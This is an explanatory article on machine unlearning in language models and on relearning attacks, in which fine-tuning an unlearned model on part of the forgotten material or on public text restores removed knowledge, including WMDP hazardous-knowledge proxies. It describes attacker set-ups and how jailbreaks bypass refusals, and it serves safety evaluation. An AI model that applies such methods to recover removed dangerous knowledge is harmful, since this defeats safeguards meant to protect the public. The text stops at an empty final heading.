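# Relearning forgotten knowledge: fine-tuning unlearned language models on forget-set subsets or public text

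## What are unlearning and relearning?

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer produces specific knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that knowledge might be a private person's details, passages of a novel, or facts that would help someone build a weapon. Relearning brings the knowledge back by training the unlearned model a little further, in many experiments even when the new text does not contain it.

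### Loss, fine-tuning and the reasons to forget

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. Training computes the gradient of this loss, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Pretraining repeats that step over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of texts. LoRA, a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

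Privacy was the first reason to want models to forget. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, describe a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article who would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. European and Californian law gives such people a right to deletion, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, cite as one of the origins of the field. Copyright is a second reason, since models can reproduce the text of books. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, cite lawsuits such as Tremblay v. OpenAI and Kadrey v. Meta Platforms.

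The newest motive for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around a refusal with a prompt designed to bypass it, called a jailbreak. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model is safer because even a successful jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. This argument holds only if unlearning has actually removed the knowledge.

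The cleanest way to make a model forget unwanted texts would be to delete them from the training data and train a new model. Unlearning tries to match this new model, called the retrained reference. Retraining a large model is too expensive, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, add that pretraining sets are so big that filtering them and starting over is impractical. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the weights of the finished model (the base model). They use a forget set, the texts or facts to remove, and usually a retain set, a sample of what the model should keep.

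### How the main methods work

Write $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training backwards on the forget set. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

which is the ordinary loss with its sign flipped. If descent on these texts put the knowledge in, the thought goes, ascent should take it out. The trouble is that this quantity has no floor. Zhang and colleagues show on a simple classifier that the push on an example stays about as strong after the model has stopped predicting it, so the weights keep moving at a constant rate. Language models under gradient ascent soon lose their general abilities and produce gibberish, an outcome that they call catastrophic collapse.

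Gradient difference adds a counterweight. With $L(D)$ for the ordinary loss on a set of texts, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{GD}}=-L(D_{\text{forget}})+\alpha\,L(D_{\text{retain}}),$$

so the model gets worse on one set while it goes on practising the other. Maini and colleagues use $\alpha=1$; Deeb and Roger tune it, and at $\alpha=0$ the method is plain gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) repairs the missing floor instead. Preference training normally shows a model pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Zhang and colleagues keep only the worse half and put the forget set there:

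$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, the gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start the two models agree, so $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. As the model forgets an answer, $r$ and the multiplier fall towards 0, so examples it has already forgotten have little effect on the weights. When $\beta$ is very small, NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent. In theory, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does, and in experiments it was the first method to give reasonable results when unlearning half of a benchmark's training data.

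SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues in 2023, alternates between two training steps. The first pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the base model's. The second pulls its predictions on the retain set back towards the base model's and also lowers the ordinary loss on that set. In both steps, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

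Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed, works on the inside of the model. Each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and hands them to the next layer. RMU picks a layer and trains it so that forget-set text produces noise there. In the form that Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, give, leaving out the average over tokens, the loss is

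$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ stands for the activations, $u$ is a noise vector and $c$ sets its size. The second term holds the activations on other text where they were. For that text Li and colleagues chose Wikitext, a corpus drawn from Wikipedia, because retain text close to the forgotten subject tended to make the model relearn it. So relearning was already a practical nuisance for the people designing the methods.

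The relabelling method of Eldan and Russinovich (2023), known from the title *Who's Harry Potter?*, never pushes the loss up at all. It writes new labels for the old text and fine-tunes on those. A dictionary first swaps telltale terms for generic ones. For the remaining tokens the method trains a second copy of the model even harder on Harry Potter and compares the scores that the two copies give to each candidate token:

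$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}).$$

If extra training on the Harry Potter books raises a token's score, the token probably reflects knowledge of the books, so the formula lowers its score. The token with the highest score after this adjustment becomes the new label, which a model not trained on the books might plausibly have produced.

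*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) sorts unlearning methods into three families. The first is divergence-driven optimization, which includes NPO, and the second is representation misalignment, which includes RMU. The third trains a model to decline, with answers such as "I don't know". Papers from 2026 still test NPO and RMU. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses them, along with gradient ascent, as its representative methods, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) includes both among the five it tests.

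### Three benchmarks

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write them from preset attributes such as birthplace and genre. In one pair, the question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. Because the authors are fictitious, no model can have learned about them in pretraining, so the experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. For the same reason, the retrained reference requires only another fine-tuning run, on the remaining authors.

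The main TOFU score uses that reference. For each forgotten question, the experimenter divides the average probability of several wrong answers (such as that Montenegro writes romance) by the probability of a reworded correct one. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference. None of the four methods in the original experiments passed this threshold, even on the smallest forget set, which covers two authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) nonetheless calls TOFU "the de facto testbed" of the field.

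WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests whether a method can remove knowledge that models pick up in pretraining. It has 3,668 four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. As a proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used facts that are closely related to the dangerous ones or lead up to them, and had experts remove anything sensitive. Unlearning methods train on separate text about the same subjects, not on the questions, so they have to generalize. A method succeeds if it brings the model's score close to 25%, the level of guessing, with little loss on tests of general knowledge. In a run by Hu and colleagues, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 52% to 31%. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to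 put the facts together.

WHP (Who's Harry Potter) is the model that Eldan and Russinovich made by applying their relabelling to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. On their "Familiarity" measure, GPT-4's rating of how well a model continues passages set in the Potter world, it scored 77% lower than the original. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, suspected that this measure overstated the unlearning, since a high rating requires Potter-specific words and the relabelling trains the model not to use them. When they asked trivia questions instead, the WHP model did about as well as the original, and somewhat better on short answers. Later experiments called WHP often use their own version of the model. Hu and colleagues, for instance, fine-tune Llama-2 on Potter text before making it unlearn that text. This makes their WHP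 closer to TOFU than to WMDP, because it partly tests knowledge that they had just added.

### Relearning as a pipeline of three models

Li and colleagues tested whether RMU's effect would hold under attack. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's activations, and they ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts. Neither method recovered the knowledge. Unlike fine-tuning, both leave the model's weights unchanged.

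Yoon and colleagues give a convenient notation. The base model $f_{\text{base}}$ has the knowledge. An unlearning method turns it into the unlearned model $f_{\text{unlearn}}$, using the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$ and often a retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$. Fine-tuning on a relearn set $D_{\text{relearn}}$ then produces the relearned model $f_{\text{relearn}}$:

$$f_{\text{base}}\;\xrightarrow{\;D_{\text{forget}},\,D_{\text{retain}}\;}\;f_{\text{unlearn}}\;\xrightarrow{\;D_{\text{relearn}}\;}\;f_{\text{relearn}}.$$

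The experimenter tests all three on a target set $D_{\text{target}}$, a part of the forget set that shares no items with the relearn set. If the relearn set also doesn't contain the answers in any other form, researchers call this benign relearning. The same fine-tuning should not improve the target-set performance of $f_{\text{retrain}}$, a model trained without the forget set.

A TOFU example from Hu and colleagues shows the three stages. The invented novelist Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti has written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When given the first title and asked to continue the list, the base model named the second. After gradient ascent, the model answered "Tensor Law" and then repeated itself. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on question pairs that mention only "Promise by the Seine", and after 30 steps it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. This is a favourable case,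 since the same model produced a nonsense title at 15 steps, and by 48 it had overfitted and made up a variation on the title in the prompt.

Relearning doesn't require the base model or a complete copy of the forget set, but the attacker must be able to fine-tune the unlearned model. Hu and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker who can. The first has weights that the developer published and a computer powerful enough to train the model. Small models need only modest hardware. Maini and colleagues ran all their TOFU experiments, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, on two workstation graphics cards. The second kind of attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service, who uploads text and can use the resulting model without seeing its weights. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider of such a service run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before the model is deployed.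 A developer can't do this for published weights that someone has already downloaded.

Relearning may also be accidental. A firm might fine-tune an unlearned model on its own medical documents and restore knowledge that the developer had meant to remove. Yoon and colleagues include such inadvertent recovery in their definition of relearning. Some experimental evidence supports this possibility. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), a study of RMU and an older method called LLMU, retraining on benign data undid the unlearning.

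Testing forgetting by relearning is older than language-model unlearning. Deeb and Roger trace it to Golatkar and colleagues in 2020 and Tarun and colleagues in 2023, who measured relearning time, the number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain its accuracy on the forgotten data. A short relearning time suggests that the method hid the knowledge without removing it. The test was still rare for language models in February 2024, when Lynch and colleagues surveyed 17 earlier papers and found a fine-tuning test in only one. They fine-tuned the WHP model on excerpts from the first three Harry Potter books, using 800 sentences in one run and 8,000 in another, or about 1% and 10% of the series. The longer run brought the model's Familiarity score close to that of the original Llama-2, but not to that of a Llama-2 fine-tuned on the same excerpts. Some of the gain may have come from learning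 the material anew, because, as Hu and colleagues later pointed out, the excerpts contain the answers to some of the test prompts, such as the one about who Harry's friends are.

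## How can a test tell remembering from being taught again?

The excerpts contained some of the answers to the prompts that Lynch and colleagues used, so even a model that had truly forgotten the Harry Potter books would have improved on those prompts. Hu and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier relearning tests in general. The comparison with a Llama-2 fine-tuned on the same excerpts doesn't show how much the excerpts teach, because Llama-2 already knew the books. To measure that, Lynch and colleagues would have needed a model that didn't know them.

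Some experimenters still retrain the model on the answers. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, tests relearning by fine-tuning on the forget set itself. This can measure how easily someone who has the forgotten text can put it back. But Deeb and Roger point out that the test lacks a baseline for judging whether the knowledge was ever gone. If accuracy returns after 50 steps, for example, nobody knows whether that is few enough to show that the method only hid the knowledge.

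### Keeping the answers out of the relearn set

The obvious remedy is to test on facts that the relearn set leaves out. For TOFU, Hu and colleagues put one book by each invented author into the relearn set and asked for the titles of that author's other books. For Harry Potter, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" and then asked ten questions whose answer is Hermione Granger. When they used public information instead, they had GPT-4 write the relearning text. For Harry Potter, they asked it only for general facts about the series and its main characters. For WMDP, they told it to leave out the answers and used a second GPT-4 pass to delete any that remained.

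Deeb and Roger randomly split the forget set into a relearn set $T$ and a target set $V$. They apply the unlearning method to both sets, and the attacker then trains the unlearned model on $T$ alone. If the method has given the model a general tendency not to produce facts of this kind, training on $T$ may undo that tendency and bring back the facts in $V$ as well. If the facts in $V$ are gone, training on $T$ should not help the model recover them.

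This works only if nobody could guess the facts in $V$ from the facts in $T$. Deeb and Roger require that someone who had all the other facts and the rest of the training data still couldn't realistically work out the missing one. Two of their examples are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980, and neither date helps with the other. Some WMDP questions repeat each other or draw on the same facts, so they filtered its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. They say most of the questions they removed probably wouldn't have caused a problem for the test.

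Small flaws in a dataset can change the result. In an early version of Deeb and Roger's set of invented birth years, a few names appeared more than once with different years, and retraining on $T$ brought the forgotten years back. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, the two replaced the duplicates, and most of the information no longer returned with two of the three unlearning methods.

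### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger define removal using an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training texts had given that year instead, training would have produced slightly different weights. An unlearning method that removes the fact has to erase this difference, so that nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year the texts had given. The weights may still vary between training runs, since training involves chance, but the variation must not depend on the year.

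Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The criterion is

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid U(\theta))=0.$$

$I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the unlearned weights reduces the uncertainty $H$ about the answer. If two years are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If the mutual information is zero, someone could study the weights indefinitely and still have one bit of uncertainty, so they could only guess. A retrained reference meets the criterion by construction, provided that nothing in the training data outside the forget set states the fact or gives it away.

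Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, because that would mean training many models on each version of history and looking for any pattern in billions of weights. An experimenter can instead attack the model and count correct answers. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that an attacker who gets 90% of such two-way questions right must have obtained at least 0.53 bits of information per question. If the relearn set contains nothing about the answers, that information must have come from the weights.

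Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because the attacker may simply have failed. Deeb and Roger's formal target takes account of this. They look for the unlearning method $U^*$ that leaves the least accuracy on $V$ under the *best* possible attack:

$$U^*=\arg\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\left[\text{accuracy}_V\left(\text{attack}_T\left(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)\right)\right)\right].$$

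An actual experiment tries one attack or a handful, so the accuracy it finds is at most the maximum in this formula.

The criterion applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. A rough sense of history is enough to rule out that the WHO is a million years old, regardless of what an unlearning method has done to the weights. The criterion may also be stricter than safety requires. Deeb and Roger concede that making dangerous knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient in principle, although they think this is hard to verify.

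### Models that never knew the facts

An experimenter can check whether a relearn set gives the answers away by giving the same fine-tuning to a control model that never knew the facts and seeing whether its score on the target set goes up. Deeb and Roger did this with the invented birth years. The highest accuracy they could get from a model that had never seen them was 31.2% on four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The difference of about six points is close to their estimated margin of error (at most 5.5 points), and picking the highest of several results pushes the figure up.

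Hu and colleagues ran a similar check on TOFU with Phi-1.5. Fine-tuned on the relearn set alone, the model never produced one of the missing book titles, whereas the model that had learned and then unlearned them did so in up to 40% of cases. For passages from a Harry Potter novel, the control was a Llama-2 model that they had not trained to memorize the passages. Fine-tuning on the relearn set barely changed its score on an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 (0.145 before and 0.141 after). They report no control for the Hermione questions, and Llama-2 couldn't have served as one because it had already learned about the character in pretraining.

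Sometimes the control does improve. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. Accuracy rose significantly, although they had expected nothing to carry over between questions about different people. They attributed the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU, meaning regularities that let a model pick the right answer without knowing about the person.

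Hu and colleagues got zero from the same small model on the same benchmark, so the question format probably explains much of the difference. A model that has learned what right answers tend to look like can improve its odds among four options, but it could hardly guess the exact title of an invented novel.

Image recognition gives an even clearer example. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for ten classifiers, each retrained without one of ten image classes. All ten scored 0% on the missing class. An existing relearning attack raised their scores to between 3% and 18%, and the paper's new, stronger attack raised them to between 12% and 54%, though the models had no memory of the class to recover. A rise from 0% to 30% under the stronger attack therefore would not, by itself, show that an unlearned classifier had retained the class.

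Where a retrained reference exists, it is usually a better control than an untrained model. A TOFU reference has learned about all the other authors, so it already knows what TOFU questions and answers look like and can't gain much from seeing more of them in the relearn set. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put the reference through the same relearning as their unlearned models, using a random tenth of the forget set. The reference showed little ability to reproduce the forgotten answers at any point, while models unlearned with ordinary RMU rebounded sharply, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still in their weights.

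Such controls are easy to build only for knowledge that the experimenter has added. Nobody can remove from a finished model exactly what it learned about biology in pretraining, and unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of training a new model without that material. Hu and colleagues therefore have a control for TOFU and for the memorized Potter passages but none for WMDP, where they rely on filtering the relearn set.

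### Five ways to score an answer

Multiple-choice accuracy is easy to compute and has a known floor, the accuracy of random guessing. Experimenters usually read the model's choice from the probabilities it gives to the options, so a model can score well without being able to write a coherent answer. After Hu and colleagues applied relearning to a model that had undergone RMU, it regained 83% of the WMDP accuracy it had lost in unlearning. But when asked to answer in its own words, it mostly repeated a single token, and it regained only 9% of its lost rating for answer quality.

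Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when the relearning text has the same format as the unlearning text. Deeb and Roger unlearn on plain sentences but relearn and test with multiple-choice questions, since a method that suppresses a fact in only one format hasn't removed it.

A keyword search checks whether a particular name or title appears in the output. An unusual keyword rarely appears by chance, but near misses count as failures. For example, one relearned TOFU model produced "The Whispering Heart" for a book called "The Whisper of Hearts", and Hu and colleagues counted this as a failure. If an author has several missing books, however, they require only one correct title.

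ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text the output reproduces in the same order. The usual version of the score is $2\ell/(m+n)$, where $\ell$ is the number of words in the longest sequence the two texts share, allowing gaps, and $m$ and $n$ are the word counts of the texts. It works well for copyrighted passages, where exact wording matters, but poorly for facts. If the reference is "Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction", the wrong answer "Carmen Montenegro mainly writes romance" shares four words with it and scores $8/11$, or 0.73, while the correct answer "Her books are historical novels" shares only one and scores $2/11$, or 0.18.

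Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each free-form answer from 1 to 10. A correct paraphrase can score well even if ROUGE-L would miss it, but the rating depends on what GPT-4 rewards. Lynch and colleagues had similar doubts about the Familiarity measure, which is also a GPT-4 rating. Because the scale starts at 1, a model that outputs gibberish still gets a tenth of the maximum, so any percentage that divides one rating by another looks better than it should.

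Extraction strength, the score that Choi and colleagues use for relearning, is higher when the tester has to supply fewer of an answer's opening words before the model completes the rest. It can detect a memorized answer that the question alone doesn't bring out, but because it counts exact wording, a model that knows the fact but phrases it differently scores low.

### From scores to percentages

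Whichever score an experimenter picks, they then use it to estimate how much knowledge came back. The numbers below are invented for a test with four options per question.

| | Before fine-tuning on the relearn set | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64% | 64% |
| Unlearned model | 28% | 60% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is the relearned model's accuracy divided by that of the base model after the same fine-tuning. They fine-tune the base model too because the relearn set may improve or harm any model's answers, for instance by giving it practice with the format. The share of lost accuracy regained is the rise from relearning divided by the fall from unlearning. The share of above-chance accuracy is the recovery rate with the accuracy expected from guessing subtracted from both scores.

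$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{60}{64}=94\%$$

$$\text{share of the loss regained}=\frac{60-28}{64-28}=89\%$$

$$\text{share of above-chance accuracy}=\frac{60-25}{64-25}=90\%$$

The three measures nearly agree here, but they differ more when relearning restores little accuracy. If relearning had done nothing and the model had stayed at 28%, the share of the loss regained would be 0% and the share of above-chance accuracy 8%, but the recovery rate would still be 44%. Even a model that guesses every answer has a recovery rate of 39% on this test. The share of the loss regained can mislead when unlearning has hardly lowered accuracy. If accuracy falls from 64% to 60% and then rises to 63%, the share is 75%, although accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

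Some papers report only how many points accuracy rises. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for example, reports a gain of 27 points for RMU on WMDP, and adds that some models gain little only because unlearning has badly damaged them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that such gains are hard to interpret when the models start from different accuracies. In the invented example, a model that starts at 28% has 36 points to regain, while one that starts at 50% has 14. This second paper therefore chooses checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning and compares their accuracy after relearning.

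None of these figures takes into account the control model, which never knew the facts but goes through the same fine-tuning. If the control stays at 25%, the relearn set taught nothing that helps on the test, and the whole rise to 60% is evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. If the control reaches 40%, the recovery rate is still 94%, but only the 20 points above the control, rather than all 35, are evidence of remembering. Those 20 points are 83% of the 24-point gap between the control and the base model. In that case, much of the knowledge probably survived, though the evidence is weaker than the recovery rate suggests.

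If the relearned score were 42%, the relearned model would be only two points ahead of a model that never had the knowledge. That gap is well within the margin of error of a test like Deeb and Roger's, which has 157 questions in each of two runs. Without the control, a reader would see a recovery rate of 66% and 39% of the loss regained, and would conclude that a good part of the knowledge had come back.

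## How much returns after fine-tuning on part of the forgotten material?

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on part of the forgotten material can often restore much of the rest. The amount depends on how far the unlearning went, the method used, and whether the model learned the material in pretraining or in later fine-tuning. Most of the evidence comes from two groups of experiments published in 2024. Hu and colleagues looked for single missing names and titles, and Deeb and Roger tested hundreds of unrelated facts.

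### Missing book titles and a missing name

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 model on the whole TOFU benchmark. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn 200 question-answer pairs about ten of its invented authors, and fine-tuned the unlearned model on pairs that name one book by each of the ten. They used LoRA for both unlearning and relearning. They tested the model with two prompts per author. One asked for books other than the one in the relearning set, and the other gave that book's title as the start of a list for the model to continue.

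In the Harry Potter experiment, Llama-2-7B was first fine-tuned on the novels, question-and-answer pairs and fan discussions, then made to unlearn this text with Eldan and Russinovich's relabelling method. For relearning, it was fine-tuned on text from a single book, without the sentences that name Hermione. GPT-4 wrote ten test questions, one of which asks which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model answered "Emily", and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger".

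In both experiments, the missing keyword returned in more than 70% of tests after light unlearning, and less often after more unlearning. One TOFU model, unlearned with 30 steps of gradient ascent, produced a missing title in 40% of tests after 30 steps of relearning, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60.

More relearning doesn't always recover more. On TOFU, the success rate fell for every unlearned model after about 40 relearning steps, apparently because the models overfitted. The Harry Potter model that answered the house-elf question correctly after 400 steps answered "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600. An experimenter who knows the answers can pick the best stopping point, which is fair for testing whether the knowledge survived. This is harder for an attacker. In the Al-Kuwaiti example, the title changed with the stopping point, and someone who didn't know the author's books couldn't easily tell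 which title was real. The attacker might do better by holding back some of the material from fine-tuning and stopping when the model recovers it.

The lower success after heavier unlearning could mean that gradient ascent had erased more of the titles, but it could also reflect damage to the model's ability to generate text. After 30 steps of gradient ascent, Phi-1.5 was already answering these prompts with strings of repeated phrases. A model that can't finish a sentence will fail a test that requires an exact title, even if its weights still contain that title.

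These percentages also come from small tests. The TOFU test has at most 20 prompts, so a success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The Harry Potter test has ten questions, so a success rate above 70% means at least eight correct answers. The answer to all ten is "Hermione Granger", so a model that gave that name every time would get a perfect score. The result is good evidence that one very famous name came back, but it can't show how many of the novels' smaller facts did.

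Hu and colleagues reasoned that a surname might bring back the first name that usually goes with it, an idea they also tested with artificial pairs of names. In a variant of the Harry Potter test, they deleted the first names "Hermione" and "Ron" from the relearn set but left the surnames in. When continuing a passage about Harry's friends, the unlearned model invented a Sarah and a Tomas, while the relearned model named Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley. They report this as a single example without a success rate.

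The TOFU result is the more convincing of the two because its control model never produced a missing title, so even a 20% success rate is evidence that the unlearned weights still held some of the titles.

### Hundreds of unrelated facts

Deeb and Roger could fine-tune on a much larger share of the forget set because they had chosen facts that can't be inferred from one another. They divided each of their four datasets into five parts of 157 facts each. The attacker fine-tunes the model on four parts (628 facts), and the test covers the fifth. They ran each experiment twice, holding out a different part each time, and averaged the results.

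| Dataset | What the facts are | Where the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | The years of major events of the 20th century | Pretraining | At least 88% with all three methods |
| MMLU | Answers from a broad exam-style benchmark, sorted into subject categories | Pretraining | At least 88% with all three methods |
| WMDP-Deduped | The filtered biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | At least 88% with all three methods |
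| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | High with RMU, under 35% with the other two |

In MMLU, each of the five parts is a category of subjects, so the attacker might fine-tune the model on some fields before it is tested on another. Five other categories serve as the retain set. The retain set is educational web text for Years and WMDP-Deduped, and MMLU categories for Random Birthdays.

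Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B, and Deeb and Roger report similar results with other models. The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and one they call random incorrect answer. This last method trains the model on false statements. For example, the question about when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain has 1971, 1973 and 1978 as wrong options, so the model trains on one sentence giving each of these years as the answer.

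Any of these unlearning methods can make a model fail a test by damaging its general abilities. The main comparison therefore uses unlearned models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep. To give retraining a generous chance to succeed, Deeb and Roger tried the same range of learning rates for every unlearning method and reported the one that gave the highest accuracy on the test facts.

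### What came back from pretraining

Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forget set more than training on false statements did. After retraining on the 628 facts, accuracy on the other 157 came close to its original level, with a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method on every pretrained dataset.

Even the lowest figure suggests that most of the knowledge came back, after correcting for guessing. If the base model scored 60% after the same fine-tuning, a recovery rate of 88% would put the relearned model at 53%, which is 79% of the base model's accuracy above chance.

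Stronger unlearning made little difference to how much returned. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger ran RMU at increasing strength until accuracy on the retained material had fallen to 25%, no better than guessing among four options. Accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after retraining. Even when they dropped the retain set altogether, retraining could often recover the facts. So the methods didn't fail merely because they had to preserve the model's other abilities.

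This doesn't match Hu and colleagues' experiments, where heavier unlearning left less to recover. The two designs differ in too many ways to say why. Hu and colleagues tested for exact titles and names, while the other study used questions with four options. The relearn sets also differ greatly in size, and the model had learned the TOFU titles in fine-tuning.

Three further checks make it less likely that the high recovery is an accident of the set-up. One addresses the possibility that Deeb and Roger might have applied RMU badly. They also retrained the unlearned version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had published, and this recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost on WMDP-Deduped.

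Another check varied the text used for unlearning, and plain sentences written by GPT-4o gave the best balance across methods. RMU did better than gradient difference when the text was about the right subject but didn't necessarily contain the tested facts, which may mean that RMU's effect spreads more widely. Gradient difference did best when the unlearning, the retraining and the test all used multiple-choice questions, so testing it only in that format would overstate how well it works. Restricting the unlearning to the words that state the fact, such as the year in a sentence, made no significant difference.

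Deeb and Roger's last check used a model trained with RepNoise, a method meant to protect against fine-tuning by adding noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text. They split the RepNoise dataset into parts that share little information and searched more widely than usual for training settings that worked. The RepNoise model then matched the original model's accuracy after fine-tuning.

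Some of the recovered accuracy may come from inferences based on other facts the model still knows. The experiments cannot measure how much, because none of the three pretrained datasets has a control model that never learned the facts. With real history, it is hard to guarantee that nothing else in the training data implies an answer. For example, Juan Carlos became king two days after Franco died in November 1975, so a model that still knows when Franco died could infer the year of the accession even if unlearning had completely erased the original statement.

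### What came back from fine-tuning

Invented birth years avoid the problem because they are unrelated to anything else the model knows. Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on the names and years, then made it unlearn them and retrained it on four of the five parts of that data. The recovery rate was again high with RMU, but it was below 35% with gradient difference and with random incorrect answers.

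A recovery rate below 35% on a four-choice test means almost no recovery. The base model can't score more than 100%, so the relearned models must have scored below 35%, which is within the margin of error of the control model's 31.2%. This attack therefore gives no evidence that models unlearned with the two methods retained more information about the birthdays than the control had.

The RMU result is the paper's clearest case of a method that hid facts without removing them from the weights, and it deserves more attention than it usually gets alongside the 88%. The facts are independent by construction and the control stayed near chance, so neither inference nor the relearn set can explain the high recovery.

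### A model built to hide what it knows

The figures for the other two methods could also be low because the model hid each person's birth year separately, leaving no general tendency for retraining to undo. Retraining on some birthdays might then do nothing to recover the others, and the test would miss knowledge that was still there.

Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts had survived unlearning. They froze the second half of the layers and fine-tuned the first half on Random Birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze the first half, so that unlearning couldn't change the layers that had learned the facts, and applied gradient difference to the second half. The retain set consisted of other invented birthdays, so to do well the model had to suppress the birth years of particular people rather than withhold all birth years.

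It took many attempts to get the unlearning to work. The best version reduced the model's accuracy on the birthdays it was supposed to forget from 98% to 35%, and scored 82% on those it was supposed to keep. Retraining worked on the first attempt and quickly raised the 35% to 83%, about level with the birthdays the model was supposed to keep. The model had then regained 76% of the accuracy it had lost on the forgotten birthdays.

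This result makes the low recovery in the main experiment harder to dismiss. Retraining can bring back invented birthdays after gradient difference, even when the model has to hide them person by person, so the attack isn't simply too weak for this kind of fact. When gradient difference could change every layer, the same attack recovered almost nothing, as one would expect if the method had erased much of the information. But the argument rests on one artificial model, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result carries over to hiding that arises naturally.

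They also say the test would probably miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, such as a different layer, because retraining on some facts might not release the others. The test also takes a lot of compute, since each evaluation requires many fine-tuning runs. And it works only for facts that can stand alone. An ability such as writing code doesn't divide into independent pieces, so training on one part might also teach the rest.

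### Why the origin of a fact might matter

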